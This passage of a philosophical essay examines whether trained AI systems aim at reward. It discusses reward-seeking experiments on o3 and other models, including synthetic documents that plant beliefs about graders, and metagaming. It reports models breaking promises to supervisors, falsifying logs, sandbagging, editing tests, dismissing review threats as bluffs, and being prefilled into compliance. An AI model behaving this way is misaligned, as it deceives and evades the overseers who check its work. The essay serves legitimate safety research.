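Prediction loss is a somewhat better candidate for a constitutive aim. Velleman allows that a person's cognitive mechanisms can aim at truth on her behalf, provided that their function is to track it. Similarly, the mechanisms in a pretrained network might aim at accurate prediction, which is what the loss measures. Perhaps a system must have such a mechanism to count as predicting text. But accuracy would then be the constitutive aim of prediction, and a system that edits files is doing more than predicting. It may rely on accurate predictions without editing files for the sake of accuracy, just as a cook relies on her beliefs about the oven without cooking in order to have true beliefs.

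The objective may be an end that people have for the system even if it isn't the system's own aim. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, follows Aristotle in distinguishing natural things, whose ends come from within, from artefacts, whose ends people impose. An oak grows and reproduces by nature, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie thinks that the ends of AI systems, including maximising reward, are external like those of artefacts.

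Fourie also argues that an imposed end makes certain conditions necessary, and that this helps explain why advanced systems might tend to acquire resources or preserve themselves. This step needs more support. A bed must be strong to hold a sleeper, but it does nothing to make itself stronger. A system seeks what an end requires only if the system itself pursues that end, and the fact that developers imposed the end doesn't show that the system pursues it.

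### Whatever the grader scores highly

Perhaps the system's aim is not the reward itself but "whatever the grader scores highly". This object is substantive by Velleman's definition, though he doesn't discuss graders, because the grader's verdict doesn't depend on what the system is trying to do. Telling hunters to hunt "the quarry", by contrast, gives them only a formal object, because the quarry is whatever they are hunting. But suppose the organiser of a hunt writes the name of an animal on a card, seals it in an envelope, and tells the hunters to bring back whatever is on the card. If one returns with a rabbit and another with a pheasant, anyone can open the envelope to see who succeeded. The grader's verdict is like the card, since it also sets a standard that is independent of what anyone is pursuing.

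This aim still shares a weakness with formal objects, since it gives the system no reason to prefer one edit over another until the system has some belief about the grader. If the system believes that the grader only runs the tests, it has a reason to add the special case for a 3 kg parcel, but if it believes that an engineer will read the code, it has a reason to leave the special case out. The aim is the same in both cases, so researchers can test for it by changing what a system believes about its grader.

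A system that aims at whatever its grader rewards may have no grader after release. It could then only guess what some grader would have rewarded, and possible graders disagree. If "the grader" means no more to the system than "whatever decides whether I have succeeded", the object of its aim is merely formal.

Seeking a high score can be a substantive aim, but it isn't constitutive of action. A system can repair a postage program without representing a grader at all, so it can act without having that aim.

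### Two ways to learn chess

A network can learn chess by predicting the moves in records of human games. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting varied games accurately requires an understanding of the rules. They also cite 2017 work in which David Silver and colleagues used self-play, starting from random parameters and without human games, to train networks that played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level.

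Imitation and self-play objectives can favour different moves. Suppose that a player can give checkmate at once, but only 30% of the people who reached this position did so, while the other 70% took a queen and let the opponent escape with a draw. An imitating network gets its lowest average loss, about 0.61, by matching those proportions. Assigning 99% to checkmate and 1% to the capture would raise its average loss to about 3.23. The imitation objective therefore penalises the network for choosing the win more often than people do, which self-play would reward.

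But if both networks play chess, then on Katsafanas's account both aim at checkmate, or at least a draw. The imitator is like a club player who tries to win but overlooks the winning move. Its aim comes from playing chess, not from its training objective. The aim and the objective can differ in the self-play network too. If someone froze its parameters and then changed the training program to reward defeats, the network would still play to win.

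It is harder to establish that the imitator is playing chess. A novice who plays two masters by post can send each of them the other's moves. His moves will be excellent, but he won't choose any of them in order to give checkmate. An imitating network has no master to copy in a new position, so it has to work out where the threats are, but it may use them only to predict what a person would play. One test would be to have the network take over as White in a game where White has plainly been trying to lose. A network that aimed at checkmate would try to rescue the position, while a pure imitator would probably keep playing to lose.

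If aiming at checkmate is part of what makes an activity chess, we can't first establish that a network is playing chess and then infer its aim. Likewise, the postage repair could be part of writing a working program or part of an exercise in passing tests, and we would need to know the system's aim to tell which.

An activity's aim also lasts only as long as the activity. A language model can play chess in one conversation and write a poem in the next, so the aim of checkmate can't be what makes all of its outputs actions.

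### Acting in character

The remaining candidate comes closest to Velleman's own. A language model trained on stories learns to continue them in keeping with their characters. Marks and colleagues give the example of Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model must track what Linda and David each want and know. The persona selection model is the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many such characters, or personas, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. If this is right, the Assistant's character largely explains what the system does.

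This resembles Velleman's theory, though Marks and colleagues don't make the comparison. Velleman's agent forms an expectation about what he will do, based on what would make sense for him, and then does it. A language model assigns probabilities to what the Assistant would write next, and the words sampled from those probabilities become what the Assistant writes.

Velleman's contrast between accepting something because it is true and making it true by accepting it applies here too. In pretraining the model can only try to match text that already exists, whereas in a conversation its predictions help determine what the text will be.

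The evidence for the hypothesis comes partly from how models generalise. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German, though its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another case, someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued by saying that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock goal in stories about AI takeover, and Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

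Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another group found a direction in models' internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This direction was present before the models were trained as assistants, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

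They are also unsure how much the hypothesis explains. In one of their tests, a user's message says that a coin will decide the next task, with heads for a probability problem and tails for a script to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model it came from usually gave the two results about equal probability. The user is the one speaking in these messages, so a faithful simulation should not reflect the Assistant's preferences. The underlying network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into other characters. The test doesn't distinguish these explanations, but it is evidence against the view that the trained network is still a neutral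 predictor.

### A character without a wish to understand itself

The comparison with Velleman's theory fails first because of the role he gives to motivation. In his theory, an agent's expectation leads to action through the agent's desire for self-understanding. In a language model, the sampling program makes this connection, and it would do so whether or not the model wanted to understand itself.

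If someone writes the opening of the Assistant's reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement to help, the model often goes on to help with a request it would otherwise refuse. Although this looks like an effort to remain intelligible, it could also come from predicting text well, which requires keeping every character consistent. The model can write a character, David, who gives Linda a lukewarm reference because that makes sense for him, without taking itself to be David.

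Marks and colleagues imagine developers who want a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge ends in 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. It learns to answer most questions as Alice and to switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. Neither character lies, and every answer makes sense for the character who gives it. An agent who wanted to understand himself would also need to make sense of the switch, but neither Alice nor Bob is aware of it.

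Acting in character also fails Katsafanas's conditions. A user once sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and the model replied with a long piece of Python code, which was a plausible continuation of a file but not something the Assistant would say. The self-play chess networks had no human characters to draw on, so if they are agents, something other than acting in character makes them agents.

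Even in a system that always stays in character, this aim would not by itself determine the system's reasons, which would also depend on the kind of programmer that training selected. A conscientious programmer would report the shop's faulty test, while a careless one might add the special case.

### Is it enough to pursue given ends?

None of these candidates requires a system to judge whether its ends are worth pursuing. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that an account of AI agency needs to include such judgment. They begin with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of building machines to pursue fixed objectives, which is that people, like King Midas, may get exactly what they asked for and regret it. Russell proposes machines that try to learn what people want and remain uncertain about it, which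 gives them an incentive to ask for guidance and to let people switch them off.

Wright and Sparks think Russell should go further, because people sometimes want things that are bad or pointless. They say a machine that excels at satisfying pointless wants isn't really intelligent, and that machines should respond to normative reasons for adopting ends. They claim this would also better explain why a machine should be uncertain, presumably because it could be wrong about what is worth doing as well as about what people want.

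Velleman and Katsafanas don't address this argument, but their work suggests an answer. Velleman holds that behaviour can be an action even when the agent regards its end as bad. Katsafanas describes a minimal constitutivism in which acting is just bringing something about, and the only norm that follows is to take the necessary means to one's ends. On either view, a system that adds the special case to pass a test it knows is wrong can be acting for a reason, though not a good one. A system can therefore have motivating reasons without being able to assess its ends. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, likewise list agency and normative reasoning as separate requirements for an AI system to be a "subject" with moral status.

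Wright and Sparks could reply that they are asking what sort of machine people should build, and that merely acting for reasons is too low a standard. This is fair, but developers who took their advice would face the circle of definition. "What there is good reason to do" is a formal object until someone specifies what makes an end good, or at least how to recognise a good one. The developers would then need a training objective that measures whether an end is good, and the resulting system might aim at good ends or only at what its graders consider good.

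An idea in Sparks and Wright's companion paper (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, applies more directly to coding systems. In discussing how AI should understand human aims, they take from Aristotle the view that deliberation is about what an end consists in, not just what would cause it. A system that aims to satisfy the shop has to decide whether that consists in producing a clean test report or in charging customers correctly. Looking for the most efficient way to cause a fixed result would not answer that question. So a purely instrumental account, if it counts only causes as means, leaves out some of the reasoning that even an obedient system needs. But this reasoning works out the details of an aim the system already has, and doesn't require it to ask whether satisfying the shop is worthwhile.

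### What the account leaves open

The idea of a constitutive aim can settle how we should frame the question about a trained system. When we ask why the system added the special case, we are asking which of its aims the stored answer of £4 was relevant to, and we can't assume that this aim was the training objective.

The account leaves open which aim it was. Even if every action must have some aim, it doesn't follow that all actions share one, just as everyone has a birthday but not the same one. Every trained system has an objective that shaped it, and each of its actions may have an aim, but it doesn't follow that the objective is the aim. We need evidence to tell whether they coincide in a particular system, such as whether it still adds the special case after learning that its grader ignores the tests.

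## Testing aims by changing beliefs about reward

To test whether the coding system added the special case for a 3 kg parcel to get a high score, we can keep the task the same and change what the system believes about its grader. Once it believes that an engineer marks down special cases, it should leave this one out if it aims at a high score, but still add it if it aims only to pass the tests.

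This method can separate any two aims that would lead to different acts in some situation, provided we can change a belief that bears on only one of them. Ward and colleagues' test of intention is similar, but it guarantees an outcome instead of changing a belief.

It is hard to change only one of a system's beliefs at a time. A system that learns that an engineer marks down special cases may conclude that the shop dislikes them too. It would then leave the special case out to please the shop, and we would not learn whether it cares about the score. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a method for getting around this problem.

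### What counts as reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and lets its behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. Their term "grader" includes the reward model that scores a system in training, the program that marks a test, and a monitor that watches the system after release. A model can be a reward-seeker in some settings and not others. For example, it might think about graders when it writes code but about the user when it chats.

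Reward-seeking describes what guides a system, and specification gaming describes how it gets its score, so either can occur without the other. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game gamed its specification by learning to circle and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it had presumably never represented a grader. A language model might likewise learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering who would score the result. Conversely, a reward-seeker with an accurate grader may do exactly what its developers want.

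### Changing a belief through training

The simplest way to change a model's belief about its grader is to state the new belief in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this with short Python tasks and a note about which coding style the grader rewarded. Models shifted towards that style, but the results were unstable. With the note in the user's message, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favoured the grader over two rival authorities by 19 and 40 percentage points. The researchers then added one line that tends to make models wonder whether they are being tested, and the figures fell to −9 and −5. A model that suspects a test may do what it thinks the tester wants, or it may disbelieve a strange claim about its grader.

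The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. They described a fictional world in which, for instance, OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to a certain coding style. A language model split the description into separate facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, textbooks and internal memos. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict this text, as in pretraining. Afterwards, the model can draw on the supposed facts without being given them in its prompt.

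The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained models on documents about a fictional Claude that was driven to maximise reward and prone to reward hacking. A model that hacks after training on such documents may only be imitating the character they describe. If the documents describe only a grader that rewards a certain style, any interest in pleasing the grader has to come from the model.

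The styles did not affect whether code was correct. A Python programmer can build a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or with a loop that adds one item at a time. The other two choices were between single and double quotation marks, and between catching an error and letting the program stop.

### Why one belief is not enough

In a preliminary experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular authority and then gave each one documents about a single authority's preferences. The models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents concerned. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was then given documents saying that a European regulation favoured list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want its code to comply, and wrote comprehensions for the leadership's sake. The researchers call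 this belief transfer. The shift might also have occurred just because thousands of documents about comprehensions made them more salient to the model.

The solution was to set two authorities against each other and to train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the grader gap as:

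rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, ¬f is its alternative, G is the grader and D is the rival authority. The first term is how often f appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader prefers f and the rival prefers ¬f. The second is the same frequency for the copy with the opposite beliefs.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users instead, and about zero for one that ignored both. Both copies' training covered comprehensions and loops equally, so familiarity alone should not produce a gap. Belief transfer is also much less likely, because each copy has learned that users want the opposite of what the grader rewards.

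The gap depends on the difference between two influences, so it does not measure either one alone. Suppose a model uses comprehensions half the time by default, the grader's preference moves that rate by 30 points, and users' preference moves it by 20. The first copy's rate is then 50 + 30 − 20 = 60%, the second's is 50 − 30 + 20 = 40%, and the gap is 20 points. If users' preference also moved the rate by 30 points, the gap would be zero, even though the grader's preference would influence the model as much as before.

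Another drawback of percentages is that a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move. The researchers therefore replaced each rate p with its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), for the main results on coding style. On this scale, a rise from 50% to about 92% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 99%, because both multiply the odds by 11.

The researchers compared the grader with three alternatives: the worldwide community of developers who use language models, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU law called the Digital Code Clarity Act. The law served as a control, since a model has little reason to think about it when writing code. The researchers also compared the three alternatives with one another to find out whether any change was specific to the grader.

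### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved partway through training, and these came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets involved a moral or safety problem, such as whether to disable a monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

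Between the early and late checkpoints, the gap in the grader's favour grew on average against every rival, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on short programming problems. In tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, however, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had shifted towards the grader was only 0.17, so it had more likely shifted towards users.

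Averaged over all 14 sets, the estimated probability of growth rounds to 1 for every pairing that includes the grader. This overstates the certainty, because the calculation accounts for the limited number of answers but not for chance differences between rounds of fine-tuning. The researchers repeated one setting five times, with a smaller model and an earlier version of the procedure, and the rates fell within a range of 4 to 6 points. But the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so independent sets would probably have varied more.

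### Keeping a promise

Quotation marks are trivial, so the researchers also made documents about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to finish a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

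| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Broke promise when the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's figures fit an aim of winning the grader's approval, at least when the grader and the leadership disagree. They rule out several other simple aims. If the checkpoint had aimed only to complete tasks, both copies would usually have broken the promise, and if it had aimed only to keep promises, neither would have. If it had aimed to please the leadership, the two figures would have been reversed.

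The documents did not teach the late checkpoint to lie, since it broke its promise about as often before reading any of them as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. Presumably the model already assumed this about the grader. Learning that the grader rewards honesty almost eliminated the lying. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of which behavior the documents said the grader rewards.

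The situations in the documents resembled the promise task, so the models might have learned only how to behave in that sort of case. The researchers therefore also tested them on a different task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. But the experiments on honesty used only these two checkpoints and only one alternative to the grader.

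### Models with known preferences

Nobody knows independently what o3 aims at, so the researchers also tried the method on models they knew more about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when it trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. One started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the other from Kimi K2.5, whose parameters are both public. The grader gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three rivals, was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheats. The corresponding figures for Kimi K2.5 were 2 and 15. These results agree with Redwood's own impression that the gpt-oss model became reward-seeking faster.

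The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, and a narrow habit of editing test files would not lead a model to write comprehensions because a grader favors them. The training had apparently made the gpt-oss model more responsive to graders in general. The small rise in Kimi K2.5 suggests that a model can learn to cheat without its responsiveness to graders increasing as much.

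Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. On comprehensions, for example, the version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. But on the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

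The researchers blame this failure on the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the version for users was the least consistent of the three when asked directly whom it served. But in a test of how the three versions acted before any document training, the version for users sided with its authority 72% of the time, against 67% for the grader's version and 70% for the leadership's. By that measure it had learned its preference as well as the others had, so the method may be partly at fault.

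Training to please users did move the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. The method therefore seems more reliable for detecting a change in a model than for establishing which authority the model favours overall. This gives some support to the trend in o3, because that trend is a change.

### What else could produce the gap

The fine-tuning may alter the aim it is supposed to reveal. Before fine-tuning on the documents, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b sided with their own authority in about 70% of cases. Afterwards they did so in only 37 to 46%, though they still chose their own authority about three times as often as either of the others. If the documents weaken every model's preferences equally, the measured gaps are too small but the trend is sound. If preferences from late in training are harder to weaken, that could explain part of the trend. Højmark and colleagues did not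 compare the original and fine-tuned models broadly on unrelated tasks, which might have revealed other side effects.

Another possible explanation is that the models mostly remembered the grader's preference. When the o3 checkpoints referred to the documents in their written reasoning, they almost always recalled what the grader wanted and hardly ever what anyone else wanted. A model that remembers only the grader's preference isn't choosing the grader over the user. Coding tasks may remind models of graders more than of executives or regulations, and this tendency may grow with training.

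The researchers reply that selective memory can itself come from a model's preferences. The version of gpt-oss-120b that served OpenAI's leadership correctly reported the EU law's preference only 27% of the time when it had read about both authorities. It was right every time when it had read only the same documents about the law. This shows that the documents could teach the preference and that something about the competition with the leadership interfered. The o3 checkpoints could also report the preferences well when asked directly, and this ability did not change consistently over training.

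Setting the grader against an authority just as closely connected with coding, such as Python's official style guide, would better address the worry about memory. The researchers suggest this experiment but have not run it. They did repeat the analysis using only answers in which the model recalled the documents correctly, and the grader's advantage still grew. But on each of the ten added sets of tasks, this restriction kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers.

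The authorities' supposed preferences are also rather odd. In one document, a speaker at a company meeting quotes OpenAI's chief executive describing double quotation marks as a commitment. A model with long experience of graders might readily believe that they check quotation marks but struggle to believe that executives care. When the researchers asked two checkpoints to rate the documents for realism, the later one gave slightly lower ratings for every authority. This is weak evidence that the model had not come to find claims about graders easier to believe than claims about executives.

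Another difficulty is that the fictional users are developers around the world, not the person who set the task, and that person has expressed no view about loops. A system that aims to satisfy the person it is working for therefore has only a weak reason to follow the developers' general preference, and it could follow the grader's preference on style without acting against its user. This objection applies less to the promise experiment, because the supervisor the model deceives there is part of the task.

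The experiments that stated the beliefs in the prompt did not reproduce the trend. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the early checkpoint favoured it more when the note was in the developer or system message. Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint's long speculation about the purpose of the test distorted the results. The late checkpoint had also become worse at following instructions in general.

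These explanations are plausible, but the researchers trust the documents over the prompts partly because the documents produced the increase they expected, and whether there was an increase is the question being tested. A better reason is that a model has less cause to suspect a test when it learned the information in training. The researchers scanned about 80,000 answers and found one in which a model considered that the information about graders might be a red herring. The scan would have missed any doubts the models didn't express, and a more capable model might see through the documents.

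All the evidence about the trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and the model had no safety training. Safety training might reduce the gap, or it might teach the model what safety graders reward. The original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained for safety before release, still favoured the grader by an average of 33 points on comprehensions, though this doesn't show what effect the safety training had. As of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the o3 measurements.

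### Approval for its own sake

A model might please its grader because it wants approval for its own sake, or because approval helps it get something else. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that pleases its grader to avoid modification. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both motives, and a large grader gap is equally likely under each. The model's written reasoning may not show which motive it has, since it can discuss how to satisfy a grader without mentioning why it wants to.

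*11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking* proposes to tell the two apart by changing the model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its chances of achieving its long-term goal, rather than its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Suppose the coding system mainly wants to go on producing working code, and it pleases its grader because it expects developers to retrain it if its scores are low. If it came to believe that nobody uses the scores, it should stop trying to please the grader, whereas a system that wanted approval for its own sake should keep trying.

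Even this experiment could misclassify a system that wants reward in the strict sense, the signal that changes its parameters, and not just a good mark. Once such a system believed that nobody used the scores in training, it would lose interest in them and look like a system that had wanted them only as a means to something else. To avoid this, the documents would have to separate a score's effect on training from its effect on everything else the system might want.

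The answer would affect how we should expect the system to behave after release. A system that pleases graders only to protect another aim has no reason to keep pleasing them once they can no longer affect that aim. A system that wants approval for its own sake might keep looking for a grader to please, and its behaviour would then depend on who it thought its grader was.

### Turner's prediction

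In December 2025 Turner also set out what would refute his prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that puts reward first. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His prediction fails if a published result demonstrates all of the following:

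1. A system trained by reinforcement learning makes that choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
2. The tendency comes from standard training, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering its reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second prediction allows that a model might seek reward only because it has read that AI systems do. To refute it, researchers would also need evidence that such reading was not the cause. They could, for example, find the same behaviour in a model whose training text contained nothing about AI.

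Turner supports his view with *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually towards editing its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This fits his prediction, but the model is now old, and the count covers only what it did. A system that wanted reward might also have left the function alone if it expected people to catch it tampering.

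Turner recognised this kind of difficulty, writing that researchers had no reliable way to test why an AI system takes a particular action and that, as far as anyone could tell, the cheating they had seen was almost purely specification gaming. The experiments with o3 provide an imperfect test of the sort he found lacking, and they make his claim about specification gaming harder to maintain. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward, so it had not just happened on behaviour that scored well.

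The experiments still don't meet his criteria, because none of the main ones made the model choose between reward and the task. The code worked in either style, and breaking the promise was a way to complete the task, so the 87% figure has no bearing on the 70% threshold. In one example that comes closer, a user asked for a random odd number, a note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint answered 4. But the researchers hand-picked this example, and a note in the prompt is the kind of evidence they had found unreliable. In some tests, the checkpoints also searched for grading scripts or similar files in a quarter to a third of attempts, but reading a script doesn't change a score.

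The third criterion is narrower than Turner's account of reward optimisation, which includes choosing acts because they maximise reward, even without tampering. A system that always did what it expected to score highest, but never interfered with the scoring, would fit that account without refuting the prediction. The o3 results could therefore be early evidence of reward optimisation as he describes it, even though they don't refute the prediction.

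They are also consistent with his conceptual claim that being trained on reward does not by definition make a system pursue it. Reward had shaped both checkpoints, which came from the same run, but beliefs about the grader affected the late one far more.

A direct test of the prediction would have to make doing the task conflict with getting reward. The documents could describe a grader that ignores whether a program works and gives full marks for any file of a certain length. The system would also need access to the record of its own score. It could then repair the postage program and get no marks, write a useless file of the right length and get full marks, or change the record.

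## What stated reasons and internal measurements show

Changing a model's beliefs by training it on thousands of documents is a slow way to learn why it acted. Reading the reasoning that many language models write out before they act would be much quicker. If the coding system writes, "To get higher reward, I should make this test pass," just before it adds the special case for a 3 kg parcel, it appears to have stated its reason.

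### Four readings of one sentence

Turner points out that a sentence like this could mean at least four things. The system may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating language from pretraining text in which AI systems think about reward. It may want reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Or it may want reward for its own sake.

Systems that act for different reasons can all say "reward", so we have to look at what else they do. A system that uses the word loosely won't write a useless file just because the grader would give the file full marks, and one that wants reward only to avoid retraining should lose interest in reward once it believes nobody will retrain it.

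A learned way of talking is harder to test for. We could delete the sentence and let the system continue from there. If it adds the special case just as often, writing the sentence made little difference, though the network may have done the same reasoning internally. If it adds the special case less often, the sentence helped to produce it. But the sentence may still have come from stories about AI, because a system that has learned to talk like a machine obsessed with reward may also have learned to act like one.

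The timing of the system's stated reason also matters. Reasoning that comes before the edit can be a cause of it, because the system produces the edit from text that includes that reasoning. If the shop asks for an explanation afterwards, the answer can't have caused the edit, and the system may be guessing at a likely reason by looking at the edit, as an outsider would.

### Reasoning about oversight

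In tabletop games, a player is metagaming if she chooses her character's actions using knowledge from outside the game. She might open a door because she knows that the person running the game spent all week drawing the room behind it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of its task. If the shop has told the coding system that an engineer will check the charges, reasoning about that engineer isn't metagaming, but wondering whether there are hidden tests is. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and without being right about what the grader wants.

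They too studied o3 during reinforcement learning, before it had any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. In engineering tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the wider sense, as judged by another model reading the reasoning, rose in both kinds of test. A search only for remarks about alignment tests would therefore have missed the change in the engineering tests.

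In a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the rise there probably wasn't just a result of the model writing more.

Another comparison is evidence against the suggestion that the model had only picked up a phrase. In this task, the model knows it is taking a test and learns that developers won't deploy it if it scores above a certain threshold. This gives it an incentive to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Over training, the model reasoned more and more about the evaluation. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya reversed the rule, so that a score below the threshold would block deployment, there was no such increase. A mere habit of talking about tests should have shown up in both versions, so the model's reasoning was sensitive to what it stood to gain or lose.

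It is less clear how far the reasoning matched the acts. In one example, the instructions told the model not to use code to work out answers. The model considered whether anyone would penalise it for using code, concluded that they could see what it ran, and decided to obey. Obeying was right, but the reason it gave would no longer apply if nobody could see. In another task, the model fills in a survey privately and then has to give a copy to a safety board, which may deny it upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. During training, reasoning about reward and oversight became more common in this task, while the rate of misaligned acts stayed high and ended close to where it started. The reasoning could still have affected the acts by leading the model to lie in some attempts and tell the truth in others.

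In the released version of o3, which had gone through safety training, the two measures sometimes moved together. On the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers, and misaligned acts fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On the sandbagging task, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned acts rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a third task, where the model has to admit it can't complete an impossible coding problem, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

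The log result may be a success, but a model that had learned not to mention the grader would produce the same figures as one whose behavior no longer depended on it, provided the first model also behaved well whenever it suspected a check. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to distinguish the two cases.

An earlier experiment on o3 provides better evidence that such reasoning can affect what the model does. When researchers added sentences such as "This might be an alignment test" to the model's reasoning, or removed them, its rate of covert misbehaviour changed. This partly meets Davidson's requirement that an agent act because of a reason and not merely have it. But the experiment doesn't show how the sentences affected the model's behaviour. They might make the model look for what the tester wants, or just trigger associations with the many texts in which AI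 systems under test behave well.

A model's vocabulary can also make its stated reasons hard to interpret. Over training, o3 came to use words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking on it from outside the scenario, and the researchers discovered this only by reading a great deal of its reasoning. It also used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI", in connection with almost anything to do with tests, deception or alignment. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. So a system can mean something vaguer than reward when it says "reward", and it can think about its grader without using any of the expected words.

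Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that they could not tell directly from o3's written reasoning why it misbehaved in these tests. Metagaming also occurs outside tests, though rarely. Manual checks confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations inside OpenAI with Codex, the company's coding agent, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures come from different models and cover only metagaming that the models put in writing.

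### A hint about reward

Researchers studying the same stage of o3's training also built a much simpler test. The model has to output a number, and a direct instruction conflicts with a hint that an odd number would earn reward. As training went on, the model followed the hint more often. The wording of the instruction strongly affected how often it did so, but under every wording the late checkpoint followed the hint more than both the early checkpoint and the released o3.

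The model's behaviour remained coherent when the researchers changed the name of the field that carried the hint, which suggests that it wasn't just following any hint that stood out. When they wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it. It sometimes followed the hint even when the instructions stated that doing so would be misaligned, so it was not only confused about what people wanted.

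Threats had some effect, but less than one might expect. The model still sometimes followed the hint when told that people would review its reasoning each time it did. In some of these cases, it had reasoned that the threat was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

A researcher on the project thought nobody could tell what the late checkpoint's motive was. One reader of the results had argued that it sought only reward on the task in front of it, because a model with a longer-term plan would not reveal itself so readily. The researcher disagreed because the model had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to think that looking misaligned would have bad consequences for it. It might also have correctly believed that developers would deploy it anyway. In that case, a model that sought reward as a means to something else would have pursued it just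 as openly. The researcher still thought it unlikely that this particular model was pursuing a hidden long-term goal, since it wasn't capable of long tasks.

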